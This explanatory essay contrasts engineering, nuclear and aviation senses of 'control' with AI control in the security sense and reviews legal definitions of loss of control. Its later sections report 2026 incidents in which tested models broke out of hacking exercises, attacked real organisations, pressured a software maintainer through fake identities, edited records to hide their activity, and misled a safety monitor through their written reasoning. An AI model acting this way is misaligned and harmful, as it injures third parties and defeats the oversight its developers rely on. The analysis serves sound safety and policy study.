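In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and some of those split other atoms. Nuclear engineers design reactors around three fundamental safety functions:

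- control of reactivity, which means regulating the chain reaction
- removal of heat from the fuel
- confinement of radioactive material

Engineers describe the chain reaction with k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Power stays constant when k is 1, grows when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Operators adjust k partly with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

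Suppose k is 1.001. If every neutron appeared immediately, a generation might last a ten-thousandth of a second, and the power would grow by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000, in one second, too fast for any operator to respond. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear later, often after several seconds. This stretches the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second, so the power grows by only about 1% per second. If k rises above about 1.0065, the immediate neutrons alone are enough to make the reaction grow, and operators lose the time they need to respond. Control of reactivity therefore depends on keeping the reactor slower than the people and machines that regulate it. A company has a similar problem when its AI agents work faster than its reviewers can check them.

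A reactor isn't safe as soon as the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and roughly 15 a day later. Without cooling, the fuel can melt. Several barriers then have to confine the radioactive material, including the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor vessel and, at most plants, a containment building.

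The three best-known reactor accidents had different combinations of failures:

| Accident | Control of reactivity | Removal of heat | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Worked | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Worked | Failed | Failed |

At Fukushima, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami cut off the power for cooling, and three cores melted. Checking only whether the chain reaction was under control would have missed the danger from the loss of cooling.

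The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), which does not include the lessons of Fukushima, uses "loss of control" for both the chain reaction and the reactor core. It says that safety standards should make such a loss less likely and limit the consequences if one happens. Plant operators are therefore expected to plan for loss of control, which can happen without any release of radioactive material outside the plant.

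AI control in the security sense is mostly about the third function, confinement. Alignment is closer to control of reactivity, since both deal with what happens inside the system. An engineer would not call a reactor controlled if nobody could regulate its chain reaction, however strong the containment building was. A company that relies on safeguards because it can't verify its model's aims is in roughly that position, but it would still call the model controlled.

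The comparison has limits. An AI might search for weak points in its safeguards, which steam and weather can't do. A reactor's useful output is also easy to separate from its dangerous contents, because heat can pass through metal while the radioactive material stays behind. A coding agent's useful output is code, which is also one of the ways it could do harm.

### Accounting for nuclear material

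Someone who steals enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium may be able to make a bomb, so the people who handle these materials have to know how much they have and where it is. This work is called nuclear material accounting and control. Accounting means measuring the material and keeping records of it, while control means using locks, seals, cameras and access rules to keep it in its recorded location.

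At regular intervals, the operators of a plant calculate how much material is missing:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and finds 508 at the end. Two kilograms are unaccounted for. A thief may have taken them, but they could also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements could be slightly wrong.

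The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. Suppose the measurement errors in the calculation have a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, and the operators investigate any gap of more than 6. They will detect a theft of 8 kilograms about 75% of the time. But if a thief takes 2 kilograms in each of four periods, each theft has only a 9% chance of causing an investigation. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 32%. This method is good at finding large losses, but an insider who knows the threshold can stay below it.

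This is the old meaning of control, in which an official checks a record for signs of tampering. Like the security sense, it allows for a dishonest insider. But it would protect a model's weights poorly, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the closing stock would be correct however many times they were copied. The company has to monitor what leaves its servers instead.

### Out of regulatory control

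The IAEA also uses the phrase "out of regulatory control" for nuclear or other radioactive material that an authority should be overseeing but isn't. The authority's controls may have failed or never existed. The phrase covers both a stolen source and one forgotten in a warehouse.

In 1987 two men in Goiânia, Brazil, took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic to sell as scrap. It contained radioactive caesium, which glowed blue, and people gave pieces of it to friends and relatives. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, though nobody had intended any harm.

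Control here means custody, so the radioactive source was out of control as soon as it was no longer with the people responsible for it, before anyone opened it. The security sense is similar when the named harm is the theft of a model's weights, because the safeguards have failed once the weights leave the company's servers, even if the thief never runs the model.

Investigators are much more likely to recover the radioactive source than stolen model weights. They can search for the source with radiation detectors, and once they have secured it, nobody else has it. Stolen weights give off no such signal, and recovering one copy doesn't remove the others. Unlike the source, a model may also be able to help itself escape.

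### Command and control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures, warning systems and communications that a government uses to decide on and carry out a nuclear attack, or to prevent one. It has to ensure that the weapons always work when the legitimate authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Military writers call the "always" requirement positive control and the "never" requirement negative control.

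The demands conflict because most precautions against a false order can also stop a real one. Suppose a missile crew receives orders through two independent channels. Each has a 99% chance of delivering a genuine order in a crisis and a 0.1% chance of delivering a false one when nobody has given an order.

| The crew launches if the order arrives on | Chance of acting on a genuine order | Chance of acting on a false order |
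|---|---|---|
| Either channel | 99.99% | About 0.2% |
| Both channels | 98.01% | 0.0001% |

Requiring both channels instead of either one makes a mistaken launch about 2,000 times less likely, but the crew will miss about one genuine order in 50 rather than one in 10,000. From the 1960s the United States fitted many of its weapons with coded locks, and it uses the two-person rule to stop anyone from acting alone. A lock protects against a thief or a rogue officer, but it also prevents a legitimate launch if an enemy attack destroys the means of sending the code.

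A company that controls an AI model has a milder version of this dilemma because it can accept losing nearly half of the model's work to safeguards, as with the strict ones in the red-team example. A government would be much less willing to accept a missile force that ignored nearly half of its orders.

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Control here means authority over that decision. The statement is not a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. It also doesn't specify how far AI may be used to detect an attack, analyse it or recommend a response.

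Those earlier steps matter because a person can keep the authority to decide while losing reliable information about what is happening. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer who trusted the system and reported an attack would also have been exercising human judgement, but on the basis of a false warning. If an AI model supplied the warning, control in the security sense would require asking what the model could achieve by falsifying it.

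### What is controlled, and against what

In most of these senses, people control something to protect it from something else, such as an aircraft from bad weather or plutonium from a thief. AI control differs because the AI that people control may itself be the adversary.

| Sense | What people control | Against what | What counts as loss | Is recovery expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control in flight | The aircraft's path and attitude | Error, weather, faults | An extreme departure from the intended path | Crews train for it, but may not have time |
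| Air traffic control | The distance between aircraft | Collisions | Aircraft get too close | Usually, by turning, climbing or descending |
| Reactor control | The chain reaction and the core | Power surges, faults, loss of cooling | Operators can't regulate or cool the core | Yes, unless the core is badly damaged |
| Confinement | Radioactive material inside the plant | Leaks and explosions | Material gets past the barriers | Only partly, through clean-up |
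| Material accounting and control | The amount and location of nuclear material | Theft and mistakes | A gap that measurement error can't explain | Sometimes, if investigators find the material |
| Regulatory control | Custody of radioactive material | Theft and neglect | No authority is overseeing it | Yes, by finding and securing it |
| Nuclear command and control | The decision to use weapons, and its execution | False alarms, rogue officers, enemy attack | A launch without an order, or an order that fails | Not after a launch |
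| AI control, security sense | What an untrusted model can bring about | The model itself | The chance of a named harm reaches the limit | Not for some harms, such as stolen weights |

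## Control and loss of control in laws and official reports

Aviation investigators have a standard list that helps them decide whether a crew lost control of an aircraft. No similar list exists for AI, because lawmakers and official advisers define "loss of control" differently or don't define it at all. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions and found no consensus on how intelligent the AI has to be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether people could regain control.

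### Five official texts

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Barrett and colleagues quote its definition, which covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition mostly uses control in the sense of directing. But the causes listed in the Code include deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals, and a heating system can do neither. The word "or" suggests that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and the loss doesn't have to be permanent. The disobedient model in a sealed computer could therefore count as a loss of control under the Code, even though it is controlled in the security sense.

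The International AI Safety Report, which dozens of governments back, defines loss of control more narrowly. Its 2025 edition describes AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Like IATA's definition for aircraft, this one takes into account whether control can be recovered. It also requires that nobody has control, so a stolen model that obeys the thief doesn't meet the definition. In the security sense, however, the developer's safeguards have failed if the model helped the thief steal it.

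California's law SB 53, passed in 2025, uses "control" in three ways. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". The law doesn't define loss of control. Another kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring", where "controls" means individual safeguards, much as it does in NIST's catalogue. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. A model's escape would not count as a loss-of-control incident under SB 53 if it hurt no one, but the developer might still have to report it if the model had used deception in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

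The bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 has the broadest definition of loss of control. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate, among other things, the likelihood of "loss-of-control" scenarios. An AI system meets the definition if it does any of seven things, such as acting contrary to its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope or subverting a shutdown mechanism. Only the last item, unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm. Unlike the aviation rule, the bill does not require a deviation to be extreme, so its definition, read literally, covers a chatbot that answers in French after its user has asked for English.

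The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a research programme on "AI control systems", without defining them. The term probably refers to ways of controlling AI, because the plan lists it alongside research on understanding models and protecting them from attack. An engineer could instead read it as software that uses AI to run a power station, since in engineering a control system is the equipment that regulates a machine. Even if the term means controlling AI, it could cover both engineering and security work, because the plan's stated concern is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, and this applies to an unreliable model as much as to a scheming one.

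The table applies three of these definitions, and the security sense, to four imaginary events.

| Event | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | EU Code | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Control failure in the security sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent edits a forbidden file but stops when asked | Yes | Probably not | No | Only if the edit is a named harm |
| An agent ignores orders to stop until staff cut the power | Yes | Probably | No | Only if it causes a named harm |
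| A model copies itself to servers that nobody can find | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if escape is a named harm |
| Officials gradually stop checking a model's decisions and can't manage without it | No | Unclear | Yes, if there is no clear way back | No |

### Active and passive loss of control

The last event in the table is a passive loss of control. Uuk and colleagues explain the difference between active and passive loss of control, a distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In an active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. In a passive one, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or face pressure from competitors, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee effectively.

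Suppose a benefits office uses a model to recommend decisions on 1,000 claims a day. At first, 20 officers check 50 claims each. The model rarely makes a mistake, so the office keeps only two officers, who can check a tenth of the claims. Over the next few years, the office adds rules that only the model can apply quickly, until neither officer can tell whether a recommendation is right. The model has never lied, exceeded its permissions or resisted being switched off. The office could still switch it off, but then 1,000 people a day would wait for decisions that no officer could make.

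Containing the model wouldn't have prevented this, because the model didn't break out of anything. The office could name "nobody can check our decisions" as an unacceptable outcome, but a better monitor or tighter permissions wouldn't help, because this would happen even if the model were honest. The office would have to train officers and keep them in practice. Good safeguards might even make the problem worse, since an office that feels safe from its model has less reason to keep paying people to check the model's work.

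Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about whole societies in 2025, under the name "gradual disempowerment". Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work, buy things and pay taxes. If AI systems do most of the work, institutions may have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety, includes this gradual change as one route to loss of control. It also describes a route in which people deliberately release highly autonomous agents. A developer's safeguards don't help if the person who releases the agent chooses not to use any. Some agents can already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and the *Consensus* reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems could soon become "invasive species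 in cyberspace".

Some research on loss of control leaves out the passive kind. Uuk and colleagues exclude it from their review, so their "weakly plausible" rating applies only to AI systems that actively seek power. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature".

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) divides this research into risk assessment, development and control. It defines control in the engineering sense, as "managing a system's behaviour to achieve a desired outcome" despite disturbances or uncertainties, often in a feedback loop. It also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety as implying that a control system must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls.

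Off-switches, filters and activity logs fit that definition fairly well. But the chapter on control also covers watermarks for AI-generated images and ways for institutions to adapt to AI. Its section headed "AGI and ASI control problem", which brings back Bostrom's term, covers AI systems that are as capable as people or far more capable, and that may "actively and strategically attempt to undermine control mechanisms".

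This part of the chapter covers containment, research on making AI systems accept correction, and safeguards that work even if an untrusted model is trying to subvert them. The *Singapore Consensus* calls the last of these "AI control" and cites Redwood Research's 2023 paper. It lists them under guardrails made from AI systems that are not agents, although in the security sense of control, a monitor could also be an agent or a person. It also says that humans should "ultimately remain in control" of AI agents, using "control" to mean authority.

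A reader who applies the engineering definition of control to the security research could draw the wrong conclusion about whether safeguards worked. The glossary defines control as monitoring a system and intervening so that it "behaves as desired". Suppose a coding agent tries to copy its weights ten times, and the safeguards stop it every time. The agent didn't behave as desired, so control was at best incomplete by the glossary's definition, but in the security sense the safeguards worked as intended. An official who funded this research would be using the wrong measure if they judged its success by how often agents follow instructions.

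The definition also makes control depend on where someone draws the boundary of the system. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter is an outside control if the system is just the language model, but building it is development if the system includes the filter. The boundary makes no difference in the security sense of control, because the claim is about the whole deployment, including its filters.

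In fairness, the *Singapore Consensus* states that its definitions only explain its own usage and are not meant to be better than others. Control engineering and AI control both include monitoring, and control theory can handle an adversary whose powers have a known limit. The chapter also states that systems which resist control need different methods from conventional ones, but it doesn't mention that success means something different for them too.

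The 2026 edition fixes part of this. It moves watermarks and the adaptation of institutions into a new chapter on societal resilience, so the chapter on control fits its definition more closely. But the introduction now lists feedback loops among the difficulties that control has to overcome, while the control chapter still describes them as a method of control. Feedback can be either, but an official who reads only the introduction won't learn that engineers use it deliberately.

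The 2026 edition also gives more attention to AI systems that resist control. It reports that models in controlled experiments have tried to preserve themselves, copy themselves elsewhere and blackmail people. It drops the heading about the "control problem" and the phrase "AI control" in quotation marks, though the chapter still cites Redwood Research's paper for the idea of having people and weaker, more trusted models monitor an untrusted one. The research on confining agents to closed environments is in the chapter on development. An official who looked up "control" would therefore find the research on monitoring but miss much of the research on confinement, which is just as important to the security sense of the word.

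The chapter on risk assessment defines "loss of control" separately, and as in the International AI Safety Report, it means that there is no clear path to regaining control. Control, as the glossary defines it, can therefore lapse without a loss of control, for example when an agent misbehaves for an hour before someone corrects it.

### Grading the loss

Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement over definitions by dividing loss of control into grades. They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic impact as a rough measure of both. They propose three grades:

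- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

These grades would help with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because an official could record a disobedient chatbot as a deviation without raising an alarm. But they measure damage more than control. Suppose a copy of a model is running on servers that nobody can find, and for now it does nothing. The problem is very persistent but causes almost no damage, so it would count as a deviation or fall outside the grades, even though it is already a serious failure in the security sense.

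The grades also don't account for whether anyone intended the harm. Stix and colleagues think ordinary malfunctions, as well as misalignment, could lead to loss of control. Their recommended remedies include "control measures" that limit an AI system's effect on the world, a use of "control" close to the security sense. They use "loss of control" for something that happens to society, and control measures are one way to prevent it.

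Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, grade the warning signs instead of the damage. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. They list seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
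- gradual drift in behaviour

The warning level depends mainly on where these signs appear:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several indicators at once, concealment or measurable harm |
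| 5 | Control mechanisms have broken down, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm |

Suppose one agent hides its actions, lies about them and secretly buys $5,000 of computing time at its owner's expense. Stix and colleagues would call this a deviation. It could also be Level 4, because it combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm. But the conditions for Level 4 also include widespread incidents, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't make clear whether an event has to meet every condition or just one. "Deviation" describes the damage and "Level 4" describes the evidence, so an official who heard both might wrongly think that the experts disagreed about what had happened.

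The benefits office case would score low on both scales. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. But their indicators are mostly signs of misbehaviour by models, and the model in this case behaved well.

### Contrôle, control and oversight

The IAEA warns in its safety and security glossary that the English word "control" usually has a "stronger" and more active meaning than its equivalents in some other languages, including French and Spanish. In English, it typically means both checking something and making sure that someone acts if the check reveals a problem. A technician who only reads a gauge might therefore be exercising *contrôle* in French but not control in English.

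The French text of the EU's AI Act uses "contrôle" for several different things. Article 14 is headed "Human oversight" in English (European Commission, *Article 14*) but "Contrôle humain" in French (European Union, 2024). The table compares this use with three others.

| French wording | English wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *contrôle humain* | human oversight | People supervise a system and can intervene |
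| *problèmes non intentionnels de contrôle* | unintended issues of control | A model fails to follow human intentions |
| *mesures d'atténuation et de contrôle* | mitigation and control measures | Ways to manage risks that developers can't eliminate |
| *contrôles de l'accès* | access controls | Individual security safeguards |

The French version of Article 14 requires much more than checking, so its duty is no weaker than the English one, even though the French word can have a weaker meaning. Supervisors must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

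English has separate words for oversight and control, while French uses *contrôle* for both. In the security sense, oversight is only one part of control, like the guards in Carlsmith's prison. If a translator translates "AI control" as *contrôle de l'IA*, a French official might reasonably think that Article 14 already requires it. But Article 14 is about supervising a system during its intended use or foreseeable misuse. It addresses the risk that supervisors will trust the system's output too much, but doesn't require them to assume that the system is trying to deceive them.

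The French word *contrôle* can also mean power over something, not only inspection. The French summary of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* mentions the possibility that society "perde le contrôle" of general-purpose AI, where the verb *perdre* ("to lose") makes the stronger meaning clear. Readers are more likely to mistake the noun for inspection when it appears without such a verb.

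### What officials are known to misunderstand

Some evidence suggests that officials know too little about loss of control. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology thought that policymakers were generally unaware of it. To test this, the institute ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants respond to an imaginary crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of losing control. They don't report that anyone mistook the security sense of "control" for the engineering one, which is a different problem from not knowing what the term refers to.

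Stix and colleagues warn that unclear definitions could lead officials to raise false alarms or miss early signs of danger, but they don't document officials making these mistakes. The IAEA's editors seem to have thought that the translation of "control" could mislead people, but their note concerns nuclear work and gives no examples of anyone being misled.

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority accurately repeat the engineering definition of control, almost word for word, from the *Singapore Consensus*. But their summary of the research on control leaves out AI systems that might resist it, so someone who read only this article would think that control was entirely about feedback, monitoring and intervention.

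This difference in meaning could cause trouble. Suppose a transport minister asks a developer whether its new model is under control. The developer says yes, meaning that the model couldn't get its weights off the company's servers even if it tried. The minister, who used to work in aviation, takes this to mean that the model reliably does what people tell it. She approves it for scheduling trains, where the main danger is an unintentional mistake in the timetable, which the developer's tests did not cover.

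## The 2026 containment failures under each meaning of control

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models they were testing had acted against real people or organisations outside the tests. These incidents are a good test of whether the different meanings of control lead to different answers, because nobody staged them to illustrate a definition.

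### Which boundary failed

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the incident more a story about containment than about an attacker.

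The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, and later found a fourth. In all four, Anthropic was testing the hacking ability of one of its Claude models with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. When the models had trouble with the practice computers, they looked beyond them and got into systems belonging to real organisations.

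AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI had a barrier around its own internal systems, and no agent tried to break through it.

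Meta and Google also confirmed similar intrusions, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

OpenAI had a boundary that its models broke, Anthropic wrongly believed it had one, and AISI chose not to put one between its agents and the internet. By the formula for control, Anthropic's and AISI's deployments were uncontrolled before any model did anything wrong, because a route to real systems was open to any model that tried it. The 112 AISI runs in which no agent attacked outsiders were no better controlled than the ten in which one did. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the lack of filters.

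### Who noticed, and when

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified the first three incidents the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing, although the earliest of those incidents had happened in April.

The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 runs, missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and is now investigating all four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That it found the known cases is reassuring, but a Claude model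 reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots, which is a good reason for METR to investigate as well.

AISI noticed much sooner. The misbehaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour it had stopped every run. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself.

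By then, a human maintainer had refused the malicious code or was about to. AISI says its investigation has found no resulting harm, but that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and this depended on people being vigilant. The maintainer wasn't part of AISI's deployment and didn't know he was protecting anyone from a test. A company that relied on such people in a safety case would have to show that they would be equally careful every time.

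### Four incidents and four meanings of control

The table shows whether control was lost in each of Anthropic's incidents. For the security sense, the named harm is entry to a real outside system. For the feedback sense, the target is the practice exercise the designers intended. The aviation column uses IATA's strict test of whether the operators could no longer recover, and the nuclear column records whether anything left the custody of the people responsible for it.

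| Incident | Security: did the model cross the boundary? | Feedback: did it leave the target without correction? | Aviation: were the operators unable to recover? | Nuclear: did anything leave custody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which ran on 15 outside systems | Yes | Yes | Record too thin: nobody tried to stop the run | Weights, no. A company's login details, yes |
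| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Yes | Yes | Record too thin: nobody tried to stop the runs | Weights, no. Users' data, yes |
| An internal research model got into an unrelated organisation's system | Yes | Yes, until the model stopped by itself | Record too thin: the model stopped before anyone tried | Weights, no. Files, yes |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outsider's system after failing to abandon its task | Yes | Yes | Record too thin: the model's own stop command failed, but no operator tried to stop it | Weights, record too thin. Login details, yes |

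The security column is the only one with the same simple answer in every row, and filling it in takes the least information. An investigator needs to know only where the boundary was and whether the model crossed it, not what the model believed or whether anyone could have stopped it.

The answers in the feedback column depend on which target is chosen. Anthropic's prompts told the models to find the hidden data but set no limits on where to look. If the target is those written instructions, the models stayed on target throughout, like a heating system that holds a room at the wrong temperature because it was set that way.

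Nobody was measuring the deviation either. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person or monitor stepped in. The only control was the instruction at the start, which makes these deployments open-loop, like a heater on a timer. To test how long an instruction stays effective, Anthropic's researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped.

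| Turns the model had taken since the reminder | Stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The correction had lost more than half its effect after three turns, and the run lasted almost 1,900 actions. If Anthropic had relied only on reminders to keep this model on target, it would have had to repeat them constantly.

The research model corrected itself when it recognised the name of a real company, decided that the company was out of scope and stopped. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If the chances weren't independent, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

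In the Opus 4.6 case, the model tried to abandon its task after accidentally making its practice target unreachable. The command for doing so failed because of a mistake in the test software, and the model tried it seven more times. An engineer would say that the sensor worked but the actuator was broken, because the model detected the problem but its command had no effect. The model then continued the task and got into a third party's system.

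The aviation column is nearly empty because every run ended without an operator stepping in. One timed out, one reached its text limit, the research model stopped by itself, and Opus 4.7 lost access to its target. Anthropic was able to stop all its hacking tests on 23 July, so it could probably have stopped these runs too. CAST/ICAO defines loss of control as an extreme deviation from the intended path, which would fit all four incidents whether or not recovery was possible. But the closest match in aviation may be controlled flight into terrain, in which the pilots could have turned but didn't know they needed to.

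The nuclear column has two answers in each row, one for the models' weights and one for their actions. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in the first three incidents. It does not explicitly say the same about the fourth, though it found no sign in any of the four that the model had aims beyond its task. An inspector who checked only that the weights were still on Anthropic's servers would have reported no problem while a model was downloading another company's user data. Some losses are also easier to repair than others, since the security company can change its leaked login details but nobody can make the downloaded user data private again.

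The answers would be different for AISI's case. An agent did act against outsiders, so control failed in the security sense if that was a named harm, although the barrier around AISI's own systems held. The feedback loop worked, but about three days late. AISI recovered control in the aviation sense.

### Recklessness without concealment

Anthropic found no scheming in its four incidents. Each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, and none of the models tried to hide evidence of what it had done. The company instead blames recklessness, meaning the models kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

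In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, on the grounds that Claude believed it was in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without context. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, while the original model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions.

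In another experiment, the researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the plan only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, already knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. When the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was forbidden, the share of replays in which the model touched the system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was only reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

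These are two kinds of carelessness, and a developer would need different training to fix each, but the difference doesn't matter for control in the security sense.

The finding of no concealment also applies only to these incidents. In AISI's worst case, which again involved Mythos 5, someone publicly challenged the agent's code, and the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task, since nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Such deception isn't scheming in the sense of pursuing a hidden long-term aim, but the people it was aimed at would have found it hard to tell the difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43 with actions beyond the scope of the test.

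*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Anthropic had the full record of each run, could rerun the models as often as it liked and could examine their internal calculations, but it still can't say with confidence what Mythos 5 believed. This supports the first premise of the argument for control, that developers can't verify a capable model's aims.

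Safeguards designed for a scheming model should stop a careless one too, but only if they are in place. Anthropic doesn't use its anti-hacking filters in these tests because they would block the exercise. Without them, the main barrier was supposed to be a closed network, but the network was open.

Anthropic checked afterwards which of its other safeguards would have helped. Monitors that it has since built to detect escapes caught the behaviour reliably. A safeguard from its coding product, which blocks individual actions that look dangerous, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. Whether 7% is enough depends on what happens after a block. In the coding product, the agent can try something else. If a single block ended the run, and each action had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, there would be a 97% chance of the run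 ending within 50 actions. However, such a rule would also end many legitimate tests.

Another monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. A schemer could write misleading reasoning on purpose, so such monitors may be unreliable against one.

Anthropic has also worked on the models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5's training left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, which the company now thinks was a mistake. Better training makes an incident less likely if someone leaves a connection open again, but it doesn't make the deployment controlled.

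### Pauses, offline training and a 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, of 18 August, gave two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach its "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI promised better monitoring and security. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the measures now in place.

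A pause is control in the sense of authority, as when a regulator grounds a type of aircraft. It shows that people can still decide whether the system runs. While it lasts, it also satisfies the security formula trivially, as any switched-off model does. What happens after 1 October depends on what the company changed during the pause.

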